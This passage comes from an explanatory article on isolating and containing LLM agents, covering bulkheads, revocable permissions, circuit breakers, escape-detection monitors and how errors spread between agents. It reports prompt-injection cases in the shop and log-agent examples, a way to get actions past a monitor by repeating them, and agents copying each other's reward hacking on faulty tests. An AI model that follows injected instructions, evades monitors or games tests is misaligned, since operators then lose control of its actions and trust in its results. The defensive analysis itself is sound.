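Common agent frameworks do not always prevent this. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) compares three and lists an explicit limit on parallel calls to each server for only one.

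### Budgets, keys and memory

The same reasoning applies to money as to slots. Under the limits set earlier, the shop's agents can refund at most $2,000 an hour. If four agents share that allowance, one runaway agent can spend it all in the first few minutes, and no other customer gets a refund for the rest of the hour. If each agent has its own $500, the runaway agent loses at most $500 and the other three can still issue refunds. The shop has to divide the $2,000 rather than give each agent the full amount, because four agents with $2,000 each could lose $8,000 an hour.

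Agents also compete for the model itself. In *HiveMind*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) ran 11 coding agents at once through a single API key for Anthropic's models. Three failed after connection errors, and each had already used about 45,000 tokens. The researchers believe all 11 would have finished if they had started five seconds apart, which would mean the failures came from a lack of coordination rather than a lack of capacity.

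HiveMind gives each agent its own token budget. It warns the agent at 85% of the budget, and at 100% it saves the agent's state and stops it. This keeps one runaway agent from using up the shared supply. HiveMind also caps the number of simultaneous requests, but in a simulation of the incident, nine of the 11 agents failed with only the cap in place, compared with eight with no coordination. The cap did not handle refused requests or dropped connections, and automatic retries mattered most.

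Separating **credentials** also limits what a thief can do with a stolen key. If the shop's tracking and refund tools use one key, anyone who steals it through the tracking tool can also issue refunds. If each tool has its own key, someone who steals the tracking key can only track parcels, and the shop can cancel that key without interrupting refunds. Tools with separate keys can still compete for capacity if the provider applies one rate limit to the whole account. In its guidance on multi-agent systems, Microsoft warns that agents can run into rate limits when they use the same hosted model at the same time.

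**Memory** can carry a problem from one task to the next. If the shop's agent keeps notes between tickets, a hostile ticket could lead it to write that refunds no longer need an order number, putting every later ticket at risk. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on such failures and suggests that dividing memory may prove more durable than filtering prompts. If the shop kept separate notes for each customer, the false rule would affect only tickets from the customer who planted it.

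Shared files and records also cause trouble even without an attacker. Microsoft advises against letting concurrent agents change the same data, because one may act on data that another has since changed. For example, two agents could both find that nobody has refunded order 5512, and each pay the customer $40.

### Splitting one agent into three

In a July 2026 guide, the software company Red Hat applies these ideas to an agent that investigates faults, in this case an online checkout that has stopped working. The agent draws on one system that holds performance measurements, another that holds application logs, and a third that holds runbooks, the company's written instructions for dealing with past faults.

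A single agent would hold credentials for the logs, the measurements and the runbooks. The logs include text from customers' requests, so a prompt injection in that text could give an attacker the agent's access to the other two systems. A sandbox would not help much, because it would have to allow connections to all three.

Red Hat therefore divides the work among three agents, each in its own sandbox. The log agent can contact only the log system and a server that runs a language model. The metrics agent can contact only the metrics system and the model server. The runbook agent can contact only the model server, and it can read files but not change them.

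A Claude model in Anthropic's cloud acts as supervisor, receiving the fault report and writing a task for each agent. A program on the company's own computers then creates a sandbox, sets its network rules, runs the agent, returns a summary to Claude and deletes the sandbox. The log agent's summary might report that an error has occurred 3,400 times since 14:31, without including any customer details from the log entries.

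Splitting the agent would achieve much less without the sandboxes. If all three agents ran in one container, they would share its network permissions, and one agent might read data or credentials that another had left in memory. Red Hat calls such a split a logical boundary, not a security boundary.

Red Hat built a demonstration with real sandboxes, network rules and models, but simulated data. In a check on one sandbox, the network rules blocked access to the model server until someone added permission to reach it. This is good evidence that the design can run and that its network rules take effect, but weaker evidence of how it would handle an attack, because the demonstration did not include one. Red Hat also sells the platform the system runs on.

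The shop could do the equivalent by having one agent read tickets and another issue refunds. The ticket agent would have no payment key, so a hostile ticket could not make it pay anyone directly. The ticket agent could still pass a false claim to the refund agent, because separating credentials does not stop errors from spreading through messages.

### Permissions that outlast their purpose

Even a narrowly scoped agent may keep a permission longer than it needs to. Suppose the shop lets its agent refund order 5512 while the agent handles the kettle ticket in the morning. If the permission lasts all day, an attacker might use a ticket in the afternoon to get the agent to refund the order again.

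Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, studies this problem in coding agents and presents Portico, a monitor that separates the stages of a task by withdrawing permissions between them. In the paper's main example, an agent has to add a timeout setting that affects two source files:

1. The agent starts with access to the first file, its test and the command that runs the test.
2. It requests access to the second file. A written contract for the task lists that file as available on request, so Portico issues a "handle", a token that works only for that file and that kind of access.
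3. The agent uses the handle to read and edit the file.
4. The tests pass. Portico cancels the handle and removes it from the agent's options.
5. If the agent tries the old handle again, Portico refuses before the call has any effect.

The agent cannot extend its own access by saying it still needs it. Portico relies on events from trusted sources, such as a person's approval or the result of a test that Portico itself launched. Even after the agent loses access, anything it read from the file stays in its context and could leak through another tool.

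To isolate the effect of withdrawal, Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that granted the same permissions at the same points but never withdrew them. Both completed all ten test runs. Portico blocked every later attempt by the agent to reread the file, while the other version allowed them all.

The result was the same for more serious actions. In six cases, a Qwen coding model used a permission properly and then received a malicious instruction to reuse it for changing a file, tampering with version-control data or contacting an outside server. Portico blocked all six actions, while the version without withdrawal carried them all out.

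These tests mostly confirm that the mechanism works as designed. A system that never revokes permissions will accept old ones, so the scores do not measure how often agents misuse leftover access in ordinary work.

The usefulness results are more informative. On a set of 37 coding tasks, each run five times, agents confined to their initial permissions succeeded in 21% of runs, compared with 87% for agents given Portico's temporary grants. Agents with a fixed allowlist succeeded in 97% of runs but went outside the permitted scope in 8%, whereas none of the Portico runs did.

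In some tests on real software projects, agents completed all 42 runs when they kept their permissions but only 31 when Portico withdrew them. Some contracts ended access too early or gave the agent no way to regain it, and some agents did not ask for it again. The shop would have the same problem if closing a ticket ended the refund permission and the customer then replied that the money had never arrived.

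Hiding expired permissions from the agent made no clear difference. A version that kept a broad range of options visible but refused expired handles prevented just as many forbidden actions. Its agents made more blocked attempts than Portico's in one set of tests (84 against 67) and fewer in another (39 against 48). The protection therefore seems to come from checking each call, not from shortening the list of options.

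Someone also has to write the contract for each task, and Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long that takes. The main tests used the same contracts to set what Portico allowed and to define what counted as a violation, so a mistake in a contract would not have appeared in the scores.

### Where the walls can go

Jing and colleagues sort failures of isolation by five boundaries around an agent. Each has an equivalent at the shop:

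| Boundary | What should stay separate | How it could fail at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| User and agent | A user's request and the operator's higher-ranking instructions | An employee's message overrides the refund policy |
| Agent and tool | The information a tool returns and the commands an agent follows | The tracking tool returns text that leads the agent to issue a refund |
| Agent and execution | The choice of an action and its effects | A script written by the agent runs unchecked and reads the payment key |
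| Agent and agent | One agent's message and another's instructions | The refund agent obeys a demand that the ticket agent passed on |
| System and environment | Outside material and trusted instructions or memory | A sentence in a ticket becomes a permanent rule in the agent's notes |

The survey classifies a failure by the first boundary it crosses and treats later crossings as spread. If an attacker writes a ticket that misleads the ticket agent, which then misleads the refund agent, the failure began at the boundary between the system and its environment. Stronger isolation between the two agents might have limited the loss, but the attacker would still have influenced the ticket agent.

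Jing and colleagues count a violation only when something that crosses a boundary exceeds the trust, authority, capability or access to stored data that the boundary allows it. For example, a ticket has to reach the agent and may inform its decision, but it may not change the refund policy.

The survey, which considered work up to June 2026, found relatively mature tests for attacks through users and outside material, but less systematic work on isolating agents from each other and on recovering after an attack has altered stored data. Bulkheads matter most in those last two areas. The five boundaries also leave out capacity, so a system could respect all of them and still stop because parcel tracking was slow.

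### What separation costs

**Idle capacity** is the most obvious drawback of bulkheads. AWS Lambda, which runs customers' code on demand, lets customers reserve capacity for one function. AWS's *Configuring reserved concurrency for an Event Function* explains that if an account can run 1,000 requests at once and reserves 100 for one function, the others share the remaining 900, even when the first function is idle. The reservation is also a ceiling, so the function can't use spare capacity when demand spikes.

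Small compartments fill up more easily than a large shared one. In normal conditions, the shop's tracking tool uses 1.5 of its 5 slots on average. If calls arrive at random, all 5 slots will still be busy about 1.4% of the time, and any call that arrives then will be refused. With a shared pool of 20 slots and the same total traffic, fewer than one call in a million would be refused. The shop accepts the extra refusals to avoid a complete stoppage when something goes badly wrong.

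Zou, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSched*, measured this cost for agents that share a computer. They ran 75 coding tasks on a machine with only 4 GB of memory, in three ways:

| Method | Tasks completed | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Run everything at once | 64 of 75 | 3,392 seconds |
| Reserve each task's peak needs | 75 of 75 | 6,837 seconds |
| Schedule each command | 75 of 75 | 3,254 seconds |

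Fixed reservations prevented every failure but took about twice as long, and on average the tasks used only 13% of the memory. The scheduler did better by delaying commands until the machine had room for them. Each agent estimates what a command will need, and the scheduler corrects the estimates from past use.

This is a strong argument against fixed compartments when the work is uneven and can wait. But a scheduler gives a weaker guarantee, because an agent can underestimate its needs. Zou and colleagues point out that when memory runs out, the container that reports the error may not be the one that used too much. Their software has to find the container that probably did, stop its command and rerun it later. All the agents also depend on the same scheduler, so if it fails, they all stop.

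Each compartment adds complexity. Microsoft's *Bulkhead pattern* recommends monitoring every partition separately and choosing how finely to divide the system. A company that serves many customers could give each its own compartment or group several together. Microsoft's guidance on agents suggests using a single agent wherever one can do the job reliably, because the overhead of coordination often outweighs the benefit of splitting the work, but it accepts that security boundaries can require more than one. Red Hat likewise advises against its three-agent design for simple tasks, since creating a sandbox, installing software and setting network rules all take time.

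**Lost context** can make agents worse at their work. If the shop's refund agent receives only an order number and the word "damaged", it cannot notice that the customer's description doesn't match the product. Passing on the full ticket would let the agent notice the mismatch, but would also expose it to any hostile instructions in the ticket. Similarly, if each customer's notes are kept separate, no agent will learn that 30 people have reported the same fault in the same kettle.

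### What two compartments still share

A diagram can show two agents in separate boxes and leave out the services that both depend on. The hard test of a bulkhead is to list everything the compartments still have in common. Red Hat's three agents have separate credentials and network rules, but the list is still long:

- **The supervisor** reads all three summaries and writes all three tasks. A false summary from the log agent could affect what the supervisor asks the others to do.
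- **The program that creates the sandboxes** also sets their network rules. Anyone who took it over could loosen all three.
- **The model server** receives the raw data that each agent analyses, so customers' details from the logs pass through the same server as the runbooks. If it becomes overloaded, all three agents stop.
- **The package index** is the public service from which each sandbox downloads software before its rules tighten. One malicious package could enter all three sandboxes, and in a real incident a shared package service joined agents that were supposed to be separate.
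- **The kernel** is common to any of the sandboxes that run on the same machine, because they rely on Landlock and seccomp.

The split still helps, because an attacker who controls the log agent lacks the credentials for the other systems and would have to get through one of the shared parts to reach them. The weakest shared part limits how much protection the split gives, so these parts need the tightest controls. Red Hat's supervisor, for example, has no direct network path to the monitoring systems.

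Microsoft advises designers to avoid, where practical, single points of failure that several agents share. Some sharing is necessary, however. If the shop's four refund agents each kept their own record of past refunds, a customer could get $40 for the same kettle from each of them. The agents can have separate budgets, keys and notes, but they must share one record of refunded orders. If that record becomes unavailable, all four must stop issuing refunds.

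## Circuit breakers for tool calls

A circuit breaker stops agents from calling a broken tool. A bulkhead keeps that tool from blocking the others but doesn't stop the calls, and each call makes a customer wait and adds load to a service that may already be overloaded.

Circuit breakers are named after the switch that cuts the electricity when a household circuit is overloaded. Engineers commonly credit Nygard's *Release It!* with bringing the idea to software. A 2024 training method that interrupts a model's harmful outputs has the same name, but it changes the model rather than the path of its tool calls.

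### Three states and four settings

A breaker sits between the caller and the service. arc42's *Circuit breaker*, an entry in an online guide to software quality, describes three states:

- **Closed** is the normal state, named after a closed electrical circuit. Calls go through, and the breaker counts successes and failures.
- **Open** means that the breaker refuses every call at once, without contacting the service.
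- **Half-open** follows after a waiting period. The breaker lets a few test calls through, then closes if they succeed or opens again if they fail.

An operator must choose how many failures open the breaker, the time window for counting them, how long to wait before testing, and how many test calls to allow. For example, Glama's *Circuit Breaker Plugin*, a page in a directory of MCP software, documents a separate breaker for each tool. A breaker opens if five calls in a row failed, or if there were at least 10 calls in the past 60 seconds and half of them failed. One version then waits 60 seconds before testing.

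The minimum of 10 calls reduces false alarms. Suppose a tool normally fails one call in ten, at random. The chance that at least half the calls fail is 19% for two calls, 0.9% for five and 0.2% for ten. But a tool that the shop uses once an hour never reaches 10 calls in a minute, and five failures in a row would take five hours to appear. One agent may call a tool only two or three times per task, so the breaker should count calls from all the shop's agents together, which a gateway can do.

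Three other controls also limit calls, and a breaker doesn't replace any of them:

| Control | What it limits | What lifts the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | How long one call may take | The call ends |
| Rate limit | How many calls go out in a period, whether or not they succeed | Time passes |
| Circuit breaker | All calls to a service, once enough have failed | A test call succeeds |
| Manual stop | Whatever a person chooses to stop | A person decides to resume |

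A breaker often depends on a timeout. When the delivery company took 30 seconds to answer each tracking call, every call still succeeded, so a breaker that counted only errors would have stayed closed. With a 5-second timeout and three tracking calls a second, the fifth failure comes just over six seconds after the slowdown begins and opens the breaker. Tracking then takes up almost none of the gateway's slots.

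The timeout and the breaker's minimum number of calls have to suit each other. An example configuration in the Docs.rs documentation for *mcp-proxy*, a gateway to MCP servers, gives one connection a 60-second timeout and a breaker that needs at least five calls before it can open. If the service hung and a single agent called it one request at a time, the breaker would take five minutes to open.

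### How one request becomes 27 calls

Suppose a customer asks about a parcel while the tracking service is down. The network library tries the call three times before it reports an error. The agent framework counts that as one failed attempt and runs the tool twice more. The model then receives the error and requests the tool two more times. The service receives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 calls for one question.

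Distributed System Design's *Part III — Fault Tolerance*, an online guide, gives the same total for three layers of services. The total rises to 64 calls if "three retries" means three attempts after the first, because each layer then makes four attempts.

Published agent code stacks retries this way. The sample harness in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) automatically retries a failed tool call, waiting longer each time. The model receives only the final error, so it may well issue the same call again.

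A breaker that opens after five failures stops the sequence partway through the network library's second round and immediately refuses the other 22 attempts. If the breaker then lets one call through every 30 seconds to test the service, the service would receive about 125 calls instead of 27,000 during an hour's outage in which 1,000 customers ask about parcels.

These figures assume the breaker sits below every layer of retries and counts each call. If it sat above the network library, it would record one failure for every three failed calls. The service would then receive 15 calls before the breaker opened, and three each time the breaker tested whether the service had recovered.

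A breaker reduces duplicate side effects but doesn't prevent them. If the payment company issued a $40 refund on every call and returned an error each time, 27 calls without a breaker would cost the shop $1,080, and five calls with one would cost it $200. Only an idempotency key would prevent the duplicate refunds.

Agyemang and colleagues explain that if ten agents hit a rate limit and each retries independently, the retries arrive together and hit the limit again. Adding a random delay to each retry spreads them out. *ContinuityBench* (2026) reports a similar surge when requests to one model provider moved to a backup that had its own rate limit. A breaker that redirects calls to a backup can therefore overload the backup.

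### What changes when the caller is an agent

An agent chooses how to respond to a refused call, whereas an ordinary program responds as its programmer specified. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* tested two open models on tools with deliberate faults and recorded what the agents did after 1,302 failed calls. They tried a different tool 57% of the time, repeated the same one 21% of the time and stopped using tools in the remaining 22%. Agents in one framework switched tools after 68% of failures, while those in the other two did so after 33%.

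When a tool fails, switching to another can be the right response, and software can do this without the model. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (Bholani, 2026) gives every tool a weight and has a program find the working route to the goal with the lowest total weight. A failed tool's weight becomes infinite, so the route avoids it. The program handled all 19 test scenarios correctly with nine calls to the model, compared with 123 for an agent that reasoned about every step. Bholani also proposes a three-state breaker for each tool, but the tests did not include it.

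Switching providers is riskier for refunds. If one payment company times out and the agent tries another, both may refund the customer, because the second company has no record of the first one's idempotency key.

**Some failed calls return no error.** The breaker on Glama counts a failure only when the result is marked as an error. In the tests of faulty tools, the faults were based on problem reports from 1,774 public MCP projects, and 19% of those faults returned wrong content without an error. This kind of breaker would not open if, for example, a tracking tool returned details of another customer's parcel without an error.

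The agent's final answer can also hide the failure. With the faults switched on, agents still finished 93% of runs, but their average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, so an operator who counted only finished runs would have noticed little.

**Agents cause some errors themselves.** *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) points out that breakers do not distinguish a timeout from malformed inputs or the wrong choice of tool. If one of the shop's agents wrote five dates in the wrong format, a simple breaker would cut off tracking for all the agents even though the service was working. Fowler's *Circuit Breaker*, a standard description of the pattern, says that some errors are normal and should not trip the breaker. The shop could count timeouts and server faults but not rejected inputs.

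**Many faults do not clear by themselves.** In the same set of problem reports, 91% of faults persisted until somebody fixed them. The share in everyday use is probably lower, because people are more likely to report a fault that keeps happening. Still, a breaker can go on testing a broken tool indefinitely, so it should also alert a person. In the reasoning examined, the agents usually guessed that they had the inputs slightly wrong, and none worked out that a fault was permanent.

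### Triggers for repetition, cost and refusals

An agent can get stuck in a loop even when every tool works. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops with no effective limit. They confirmed 68 such loops in 47 projects, and 17 of these were retries without a cap. In one of the 17, a planning program kept asking the model for a plan until the reply was in a usable format.

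That is fewer than 1% of projects, but the scan could find only loops visible in the code. The main agent frameworks already let developers limit the number of steps. Hou and colleagues found that developers sometimes leave these limits out or apply them to the wrong part of the program.

A step limit can also stop a long task that needs many steps. Published agents use more specific triggers, which cut off calls as a circuit breaker does but don't always test automatically whether calls can resume.

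**Repeated calls** are the most common trigger. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) compares each call's tool and inputs with those of the last 20 calls. The paper reports that this catches a loop within three repeats, much sooner than earlier step limits did.

OpenClaw, a personal AI agent, also compares the results. According to its *Tool-loop detection*, the agent gets a warning after 10 repeats, and the software blocks the call after 20 if the results are identical too. After 30, a general breaker stops any pattern that makes no progress. Comparing results allows for useful repetition, such as checking every hour on a parcel that is moving. The detector is off by default, and OpenClaw recommends it mainly for smaller models. *Tool-loop detection* gives no measurements of how well the detector works.

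*RADAgent* (2026) describes an agent for analysing genetic data. When its model repeated a call, the software sent it a message to stop and write a summary. This happened 14 times in six sessions and ended the loop 12 times. The other two loops continued until they reached a fixed limit on calls. The sample is small and comes from one application, but it suggests that a message is often enough and that there should also be a hard limit in case the message fails.

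**Cost** triggers the token budgets that Agyemang and colleagues give each agent. They did not test the budgets separately. They also built a conventional breaker for calls to the model provider, which opens when half of the last 20 requests fail, waits 10 seconds and then sends one test request.

In a simulation with 11 agents, all finished when every part of the system was on. One failed when the researchers turned off both the circuit breaker and a mechanism that slows requests as errors rise. This is very weak evidence for the breaker, because the test can't separate the effects of the two parts, and two agents failed in another run of the same scenario with everything on.

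**Refused requests** can trip the circuit breaker in Claude Code's auto mode. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the software stops the model and asks the user what to do. If nobody is there to ask, the run ends. Anthropic describes this as a backstop against an agent that keeps pushing towards something the user would not want.

Stopping at the first refusal would interrupt too much harmless work. If the classifier's errors were random, its 0.4% false-alarm rate would needlessly end 18% of 50-action sessions, but three false alarms in a row would be extremely rare.

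The delay, however, gives an agent more chances to get an overeager action past the classifier. At the classifier's 17% miss rate, an agent that attempted three such actions would get at least one through 43% of the time if the misses were independent. The trigger therefore limits how long an agent can keep trying but does little to stop its first attempts.

Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that one customer's team found at least one refusal in roughly 10% of its sessions. That figure doesn't show how many sessions reached either limit. None of the sources on these triggers measures how much harm a breaker prevented.

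### Stopping dangerous behaviour

In 2026 two AI companies applied the same idea to agents that might be attacking or escaping from their test environments. Both acted after models had reached outside systems during security tests.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that looks for a model probing its test environment aggressively, trying to escape from it or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When the classifier flags a call, it blocks the call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. One detection is enough to end the task, whereas auto mode allows several refusals. Stopping at the first detection makes sense for a test, because staff can rerun a task that ended by mistake, and a single escape could do serious harm.

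Anthropic built a similar classifier for reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, and modified it to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. If a model loses its reward whenever a monitor catches it, training may favour bad behaviour that the monitor misses. Anthropic has published no error rates for either classifier, so outsiders cannot judge how many escapes the classifiers would miss.

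OpenAI relies on people to decide whether to pause a model's activity. Its automated monitors read the model's written reasoning and page researchers and security engineers when they detect dangerous actions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that for the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

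The best part of this rule is that it defaults to a pause when responders are confused. They do not have to prove that something is wrong before they stop it.

But an agent can do a lot in 30 minutes, and the alert itself may take up to another 30 minutes after the system detects the activity, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). A suspect agent could therefore run for an hour, long enough for 360 tool calls at one every ten seconds. OpenAI says it eventually aims to shut down severe cases automatically.

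A classifier can act before a tool call runs, but it lacks some evidence that a person could consider. To combine the two, software can pause the agent at once and a person can then decide whether to resume. Anthropic's design is close to this, but it ends the task instead of pausing it.

### When a breaker makes an outage worse

Marc Brooker, the AWS engineer who argues for gateways, is sceptical of breakers. In *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?* (2022), he points out that large systems are built so that one part can fail while the rest keeps working. His example is a database that stores customers in three groups by the first letter of their names. If the A–H group is overloaded, Jane and Tracy can still use the service. A breaker that treats the database as a whole must either cut them off too or stay closed and do nothing.

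The same problem could affect the shop. Suppose the delivery company divides its parcels among ten databases and one of them fails. If calls are spread evenly, 10% of them fail. A breaker set to open at a 5% failure rate then blocks the other 90% as well.

The test calls do not fix this. A single test has a 90% chance of reaching a working database. If it does, the breaker closes, counts more failures and soon opens again. For customers, tracking would stop and start at random.

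A 50% threshold would keep the breaker closed, but the breaker would do nothing about the calls that fail. Opening the breaker after five failures in a row is also unsafe when there are several layers of retries. At a quiet hour, one customer's question about a parcel whose record is in the failed database could produce all five failures and cut off tracking for everyone.

The shop could use smaller breakers, one for each of the ten databases, if the delivery company's error messages named the database that failed. Brooker objects that callers usually don't know how a service is divided inside, and mostly shouldn't. The shop would also have to change its breakers whenever the company rearranged its databases.

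Another reply to Brooker's objection concerns services that run as many identical copies. Linkerd's *Making microservices more resilient with circuit breaking* (2017) applies breakers to these partial failures. If one copy fails, Linkerd's software, which routes requests between services, can stop sending requests to it and use the others. This helps when any copy can handle any request, but not when only the failed database holds the customer's parcel record.

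A breaker can also reduce traffic without stopping it. Slack's *Circuit breakers* describes how breakers in the company's system for testing and releasing code postpone or drop some requests when other services are under strain. Agyemang and colleagues' system halves the number of simultaneous requests after an error and raises it gradually when responses are fast again. During a partial failure, some requests to the healthy parts would still get through, although more slowly.

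Brooker accepts that breakers can help when a feature is optional or when failing early saves resources for other work. Parcel tracking meets both conditions. An agent can answer most tickets without it, and each abandoned tracking call frees a slot for a refund. A breaker on the order database is harder to justify, because the shop can do very little for any customer while the breaker is open.

Brooker was writing about overloaded services, but his objection applies to safety breakers too. If five refused refunds stopped the refund tool for the whole shop, one person could halt all refunds by writing five hostile tickets. Separate breakers for each customer would avoid that, but they would react too slowly if an attacker had taken over the refund tool itself, because each one would have to trip separately. The shop may need narrow breakers for suspicious tickets and a wide one for signs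 that a shared component is compromised.

### Who may reset a safety breaker

An ordinary circuit breaker resets itself when a test call succeeds, which is enough when the only concern is whether the service responds. After a suspected attack, a successful call shows only that the tool still works, and an agent under an attacker's control could easily make a harmless call. A safety breaker should therefore stay open until someone has investigated the cause.

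The agent must not be able to reset the breaker, either directly or by restarting. OpenClaw counts repeated calls only within one run, so that an old loop doesn't count against a new task. This is reasonable for loops, but if the shop used the same rule for refused refunds, any program that automatically restarted a stopped agent would also clear its record of refusals.

Letting the user decide is safer but far from reliable. According to Claude Almanac's *Auto mode*, an unofficial guide, auto mode pauses after repeated refusals and resumes once the user approves the action in the prompt. The user knows the task but also wants it finished, and most of Anthropic's paid testers approved even a clearly dangerous command.

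OpenAI is writing clearer rules for its own research on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. In July, it resumed security tests before the people responsible fully understood an earlier warning. The people who decide on a restart therefore need the evidence as well as the authority. At the shop, this person could be an employee who has the gateway's log and is not under pressure to clear the backlog of refunds.

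Anthropic has kept some high-risk training environments paused until people can review them. But in earlier checks for environments that let a model cheat, reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

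## Limiting the spread of failures between agents

A circuit breaker reacts to failed calls, but an agent can pass on a wrong answer without any call failing. Suppose the shop splits its work between a ticket agent and a refund agent. The ticket agent misreads order 5512 as 5521 and reports that the item arrived broken. Its message is well formed and arrives on time, so no timeout expires and no error count rises.

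When one ordinary program calls another, programmers have usually fixed the fields and the values each may hold. Agents often exchange free text instead, in which almost any sentence is valid. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, also warns that agents tend to assume that requests from other agents are authorised. Agents reword what they receive, so a search for the original error may not find it two messages later.

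Three things can spread this way, and each needs a different defence:

- **Mistakes** are false claims that later agents rely on. Checking claims against a reliable record can stop them.
- **Malicious instructions** come from an attacker and travel when one agent repeats them to another. Limiting what a message can authorise reduces the harm, even if the next agent believes it.
- **Bad conduct** spreads when one agent copies another's rule-breaking. A fact check may miss it, because the copied work need not contain any false claim.

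### How one false claim spreads

Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a group chat and files. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, and other agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

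In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how far a false claim can spread between agents. They used six common frameworks to build teams of three or four agents, and put an outdated notice about a data source into one agent's standing instructions. In five of the frameworks, every agent ended up repeating the claim or relying on it, and in the sixth, 89% did. Several teams included a reviewer, but this did not reliably stop the claim from spreading.

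An ordinary mistake would probably spread less than a false claim in standing instructions, because agents treat those instructions as authoritative. A false claim placed in a plain message rarely affected the team's final result, though it did in 47% of runs in one setting. More persuasive versions affected the result in most runs.

How far a false claim spreads also depends on where it starts. In two of the frameworks, a central agent directs the others. A false claim that started with the central agent reached the whole team, while one that started with a worker reached only 10% of agents in one framework and 16% in the other.

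Repetition makes a claim harder to resist. In a separate test, the researchers tracked a harmless code word among five agents that read each other's messages. They estimated a 37% chance that one message would lead its recipient to repeat the word. If each message acts independently, as they assumed in their model, the chance is 60% for an agent that receives the word from two other agents and 84% for one that receives it from all four.

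Xie and colleagues derive a rule of thumb for when an error will grow:

```
chance of adoption per message × connectedness > chance of dropping the error per round
```

Connectedness is a number calculated from the map of which agents read which others. It equals 4 when five agents all read each other, so the left side is 0.37 × 4 = 1.48. This is far above the estimated 0.025 on the right, so the rule predicts growth. The rule fails for a one-way chain, which has a connectedness of zero. It predicts no growth there, but the code word reached 92% of the agents in the chain the researchers tested. They call the rule a heuristic, not a guarantee.

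### Following an error through three agents

A more detailed model comes from Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*. They call it REPA, short for Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents. They run the same question twice, once with an inserted error, and score from 0 to 1 how much each agent's input and output change. From many such pairs they estimate two factors for each agent:

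- *A* is how much of the previous agent's change appears in this agent's input.
- *M* is how much of the change in this agent's input appears in its output.

For a chain of three agents, the predicted change in the final answer is a product:

```
final change = M3 × A3 × M2 × A2 × M1 × B × z
```

Here *z* is the size of the original error and *B* is how much of it enters the first agent's input. In the full model, *z* covers four types of error and the other letters are matrices, so one type can turn into another along the way. With only one type of error, those matrices are ordinary numbers.

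Suppose the shop puts an order agent, which looks up purchases, between the ticket agent and the refund agent. With invented values of *z* = 0.5, *B* = 1, *A2* = 1 and *A3* = 0.9, an error in a ticket would travel like this:

| Agent | Change in its input | *M* | Change in its output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket agent | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Order agent | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Refund agent | 0.18 | 1.2 | 0.22 |

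The refund agent enlarges the error because its *M* is above 1. If the order agent checked each order number more carefully and its *M* fell to 0.1, the final change would drop from 0.22 to 0.04.

When an error can take several routes, REPA adds up the products for all of them. If the refund agent also read the ticket agent's message directly, with an *A* of 0.5, that route would add 0.40 × 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.24, which the order agent's check would not reduce. Adding a direct message between two agents can therefore cancel the benefit of a good check elsewhere.

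Yu and colleagues tested REPA on three Qwen models and six ways of organising a team. REPA's ranking of the arrangements by sensitivity to errors had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, where 1 would be a perfect match. A simpler formula that linked the original error directly to the final answer scored 0.47. REPA was only slightly better than the simpler formula at predicting the size of the change, with an average error of 0.23 compared with 0.25. The shop could use REPA to decide which arrangement needs more checks, but not to forecast losses.

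In the same experiments, a factual error in the input that all agents shared cut accuracy by an average of 16–27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received the error, accuracy fell by about 2–4 points. Together with Xie and colleagues' results for plain messages, this suggests that many isolated mistakes fade out, and that the dangerous ones come from a source that agents trust or that many of them read.

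### Cheating that spreads by example

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. He told agents not to write code to fit particular tests and to report any task they could not complete. When agents worked alone, only 7% cheated by making the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer it expected.

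Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each member's code. Software labelled code "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" otherwise. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These figures are for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, but the effect appeared in other models too. When the record went from no accepted cheats to one, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%.

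Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This doesn't show that all Claude models resist copying cheats, since Vaid cites another team's finding that the earlier Opus 4.7 copied them far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Some of this gap may arise because problems that are easy to cheat on lead to both more cheating and more agents with a cheating neighbour. The overall share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds on the first problem, while no agents cheated on a second problem.

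**Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it.** An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 34% of the agents that saw it cheated. One likely reason is that a cheat in the record suggests that cheating is acceptable and also shows how to do it. A "rejected" label corrects only the suggestion. Deleting the code might work better, but Vaid did not test that.

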